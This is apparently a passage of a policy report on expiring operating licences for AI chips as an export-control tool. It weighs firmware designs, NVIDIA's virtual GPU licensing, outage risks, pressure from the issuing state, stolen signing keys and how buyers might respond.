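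A trusted clock would solve the problem more directly, because a licence could then include a deadline for the chip to start using it. If the chip has no secure permanent memory, Petrie would have it request a fresh message each time it starts. This would save fuses and prevent stockpiling, but an operator restarting thousands of chips after a power cut would need a reply for each one before it could work.

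### From a design to a working chip

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, and that existing chips could have the update within a year. The chips would need verified firmware, protection against reinstalling old versions, and secure permanent memory. NVIDIA's public description of the H100 implies that it has all three, although it is unclear how much of the memory is free. Petrie expected a more secure version built into new hardware to take two to four years. CNAS similarly estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden a security module against tampering.

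The firmware version would not stop an owner who could successfully attack the hardware. Petrie argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This is plausible for a reseller with forty chips to unlock, but less reassuring against a government, which could afford the equipment and might settle for unlocking some of its chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the tamper resistance of a firmware licence as low.

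A software mistake could undo the scheme more easily. If the maker signs a firmware version with a flaw in its licence check, owners whose chips already run that version can exploit the flaw indefinitely. The maker can release a corrected version and ask owners to block the old one, but a smuggler has no reason to agree. Petrie therefore recommends outside reviewers and rewards for people who report flaws.

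Work published in 2025 proposed more options but did not test them. O'Gara and colleagues added the choice between slowing a chip and stopping it, along with the clocks and counters that could support either. Petrie's main concern was chips in the wrong hands, although the design would also let regulators withhold licences more widely in an emergency. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead make the same mechanism part of a "Compute Pause Button", which would let an international body halt large training runs by withholding licences. No work from 2026 appears to specify or test what an AI chip should do when its licence lapses.

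### NVIDIA's licences for virtual GPUs

NVIDIA already sells a product that slows down in stages when it has no licence. Its virtual GPU software lets several virtual machines (simulated computers on one server) share a graphics chip. According to NVIDIA's *Client Licensing User Guide*, a virtual machine borrows a licence from a licence server when it starts. The licence lasts one day by default, and an administrator can set any period from ten minutes to seven days.

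A machine that can't get a licence starts at full capability and keeps asking. In the meantime its performance falls in two stages.

| Time since start-up | Graphics | Computing with CUDA |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 minutes | Normal | Normal |
| 20 minutes | At most 15 frames a second | Slower |
| 24 hours | At most 3 frames a second | Stops |

Many AI programs use CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform, so the machine is of little use for AI after a day without a licence. It regains full capability when it obtains a licence, although the user may have to restart some programs. A later edition of NVIDIA's *Client Licensing User Guide* keeps both stages, and NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference* describes the same restrictions at the end.

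The product also protects customers against licence server failures. NVIDIA's *License System User Guide* explains that customers can use servers in NVIDIA's cloud or run their own. They can link up to nine of their own servers, so that another takes over if the main one fails. A machine on an isolated network can use a locally installed licence file.

A licence server on the customer's premises has no connection to NVIDIA. The customer downloads a file of licences and loads it by hand. In recent versions, the file is valid for three years. A similar server for AI chips would keep them running if the issuer had an outage, and would stop the issuer from seeing every restart. But the issuer could not cut off any chip until the file expired, and three years is far too long for export control. Even with a 30-day file, the server would have to be secure against its own operator, who might want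 to license the wrong chips.

These licences protect NVIDIA's revenue from customers who mostly intend to pay, and NVIDIA did not design them to withstand a determined smuggler. For some uses, it relies only on the customer's contract. The two stages are also timed from start-up, so a restart resets them. An AI chip under export control would need a timer that restarts do not reset. NVIDIA's experience shows that businesses will accept short licences and a gradual slowdown in a commercial product, but it is much weaker evidence that they would accept them from a foreign regulator.

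Intel On Demand, cited by O'Gara and colleagues, is another precedent, and it works in the hardware itself. Customers buy licences to unlock certain features of a chip they already have. An operating licence would control the chip's basic ability to compute in the same way.

### The kill-switch objection

An operating licence lets its issuer disable equipment that somebody else has paid for, so its opponents can reasonably call it a kill switch. NVIDIA's location software, a milder feature, has already caused a similar dispute. Before NVIDIA released the software, TRT World reported that China's top cybersecurity regulator had questioned the company about whether such features could be back doors giving the United States access to secure systems. NVIDIA firmly denied this, and at that stage it planned to offer the software only as an optional update.

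That exchange was about hidden access, whereas an operating licence would be disclosed. CNAS argues that licences need no secret monitoring or insecure back doors, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing the mechanism's design so that owners can see what it does. Publishing the design would help reduce the suspicion that a chip does more than its maker admits, but it would not satisfy a buyer who understands the licence and objects to depending on a foreign government every week.

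An expiring licence differs from a remote off switch because the issuer can't stop a chip that already has a licence. A chip with five days left will run for five more days whatever the issuer decides. This protects the owner against a sudden decision in the issuing country, but only for as long as the chip keeps its allowance. In Petrie's design, a power cut would end this protection immediately unless the chip had a spare licence.

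### Outages and interrupted work

If a licence stops an honest operator's chips, the most likely cause is an ordinary failure, and the consequences are worse than they would be with a credential. Thousands of chips may train one model in step, so if one stops, they all wait. Suppose each chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of accidentally losing its licence in a given week. A training run on 10,000 chips would then have nearly a 10 per cent chance of being interrupted each week.

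Spare licences and local servers would prevent many of these interruptions. NVIDIA's customers already use backup licence servers, so this is the best-tested reply to the objection. Neither helps if the fault is in the chip's own meter or its record of used licences, and nobody appears to have measured how often those would fail in a large cluster.

If a halt can't be avoided, the chip can let its operator save the work first. Training software regularly stores a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, an unexpected halt wastes half an hour of work on average, or 5,000 chip-hours for 10,000 chips. A warning when 1 per cent of the chip's 6.8-day allowance remained would give the operator about an hour and a half to make a checkpoint. The chip could also keep its memory readable for a while after it stopped calculating. This would help a smuggler very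 little, since he could copy out his results but not add to them. None of the proposals discussed here includes such a step, so it is untested.

Slowing a chip down before halting it would give the operator more time to fix the problem. Suppose a lapsed chip runs normally for two weeks, at half speed for the next two and at a tenth of full speed for another two, then halts. An operator who fixed the problem within the first two weeks would lose nothing. A chip that was refused renewal would get the equivalent of 14 + 7 + 1.4 = 22.4 extra days at full speed.

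For the forty diverted chips, that comes to about 3×10²² operations, or 0.3 per cent of the European threshold, which seems a small risk to accept to protect honest operators. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, perhaps one seized by a hostile government, it comes to nearly 8×10²⁵ operations, almost eight times the threshold. The gentle schedule is therefore most dangerous in large data centres, where a sudden halt would also do the most harm to an honest operator. An issuer could give large sites a shorter schedule and require them to keep spare licences and backup servers.

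NVIDIA's virtual GPU software shows that a staged slowdown can work, but not that it suits AI training. When chips train in step, one slow chip delays all the others, so the operator would have to find and remove it quickly. A partial slowdown might therefore disrupt training as much as a halt.

### Pressure from the issuing state

A government that controls renewals could let every licence in another country lapse. Under Petrie's sample licence, chips running continuously with no spare licences would all stop within a week. A government can already refuse to sell a country new chips, but licences would extend its power to chips the country has already bought.

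O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that central control of AI chips could lead governments to overreach. They suggest legal limits on what officials may do, public reporting and court review. A company could use these protections against its own government, but they would do less for a foreign operator whose government was in a dispute with the issuing state. An appeal would help only if the chips could keep running until it was decided.

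As with credentials, joint signing would limit any single government's power. Petrie suggests that a licence might need signatures from two thirds of a group of approved regulators. The choice of regulators would matter as much as the number. With nine regulators, any four could still block a licence, so a buyer would have little protection if four of them came from the exporting country and three close allies.

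Even a well-chosen group could lose control through the firmware. In Petrie's design, the firmware contains the public key that the chip uses to check a licence, and the chip's maker signs the firmware. A government with authority over the maker could order a new version that recognised only the government's key. An owner might decline to install it, but a regulator can make current firmware a condition of renewal. O'Gara and colleagues propose that chips reject any change to the mechanism unless several countries have approved it. This rule could delay an urgent security fix while those countries consulted each other.

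Cryptographers understand joint signatures well, but no group of countries appears to have run a shared licensing service for AI chips. It is therefore hard to know whether the members would sign on time or how they would behave during a crisis.

### A stolen signing key

Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could write valid licences for any chip. Smuggled chips would run again, and the regulator might never find out, because their owners would have no reason to contact it. The theft would be easier to spot on a chip that still came back for renewals. If its attestation report showed a licence ID that the regulator had never issued, the regulator would know that the licence was forged.

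O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers might misuse enforcement mechanisms to disrupt legitimate work. Besides unlocking chips, a forger could do this by issuing a licence with a very high ID. If a chip checks only that each licence ID is higher than the last, it would then reject genuine licences with lower IDs. Chips should therefore also check that the ID is plausible.

If the regulator's signing key were stolen, the regulator would have to replace it, which in Petrie's design means installing new firmware on every chip. Until operators installed it, their chips would accept both genuine and forged licences. If the regulator stopped signing with the old key too soon, legitimate chips that had not yet been updated would halt. Operators of smuggled chips would never need to update them, so they could go on using forged licences indefinitely.

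This makes prevention more important than recovery. If each licence needs several signatures, a thief has to steal several keys. Ideally, organisations in different countries with different security systems would hold those keys. The regulator can also keep its key offline and, as Petrie suggests, let the chip maker distribute the finished licences. These measures don't protect the chip maker's own key. Anyone who stole it could sign firmware with no licence check. That key is already a valuable target, and a licensing scheme would make it more valuable.

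### Buyers who go elsewhere

A buyer who dislikes expiring licences could choose chips that run without one. TRT World reported that when President Trump said he would allow H200 exports to China, analysts doubted that the Chinese authorities would let companies buy them, given the increased scrutiny. If suspicion of location checks can discourage sales, a licence that disables the chip when it expires could discourage many more.

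CNAS replies that a small number of allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so if they acted together, buyers could not find an equally good chip that needs no licence. This argument gets weaker as other countries' chips improve. Licensing could also speed up that improvement, because the more governments fear losing access to their chips, the more they will spend on making their own. CNAS sees the same danger in broad export controls, which it says risk the "de-Americanization" of chip supply chains.

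The other reply is that licences could replace a ban. CNAS suggests promising chip companies access to certain foreign markets if they build in the necessary security, and Petrie also expects that licensed chips might go to customers who could otherwise buy none. Those customers would be choosing between a chip whose licence can lapse and no chip. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious, because they think governments might need extremely high confidence in the mechanism before relaxing existing controls, and current firmware could hardly provide that confidence.

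For most exports, an expiring credential seems better than an expiring operating licence, because the chip keeps running even if renewal is refused by mistake or with hostile intent. Operating licences are easier to justify where the risk of theft or diversion is high and the exporter would otherwise refuse the sale. No AI chip with an expiring operating licence appears to have gone on sale, so there are no sales figures to test this comparison.
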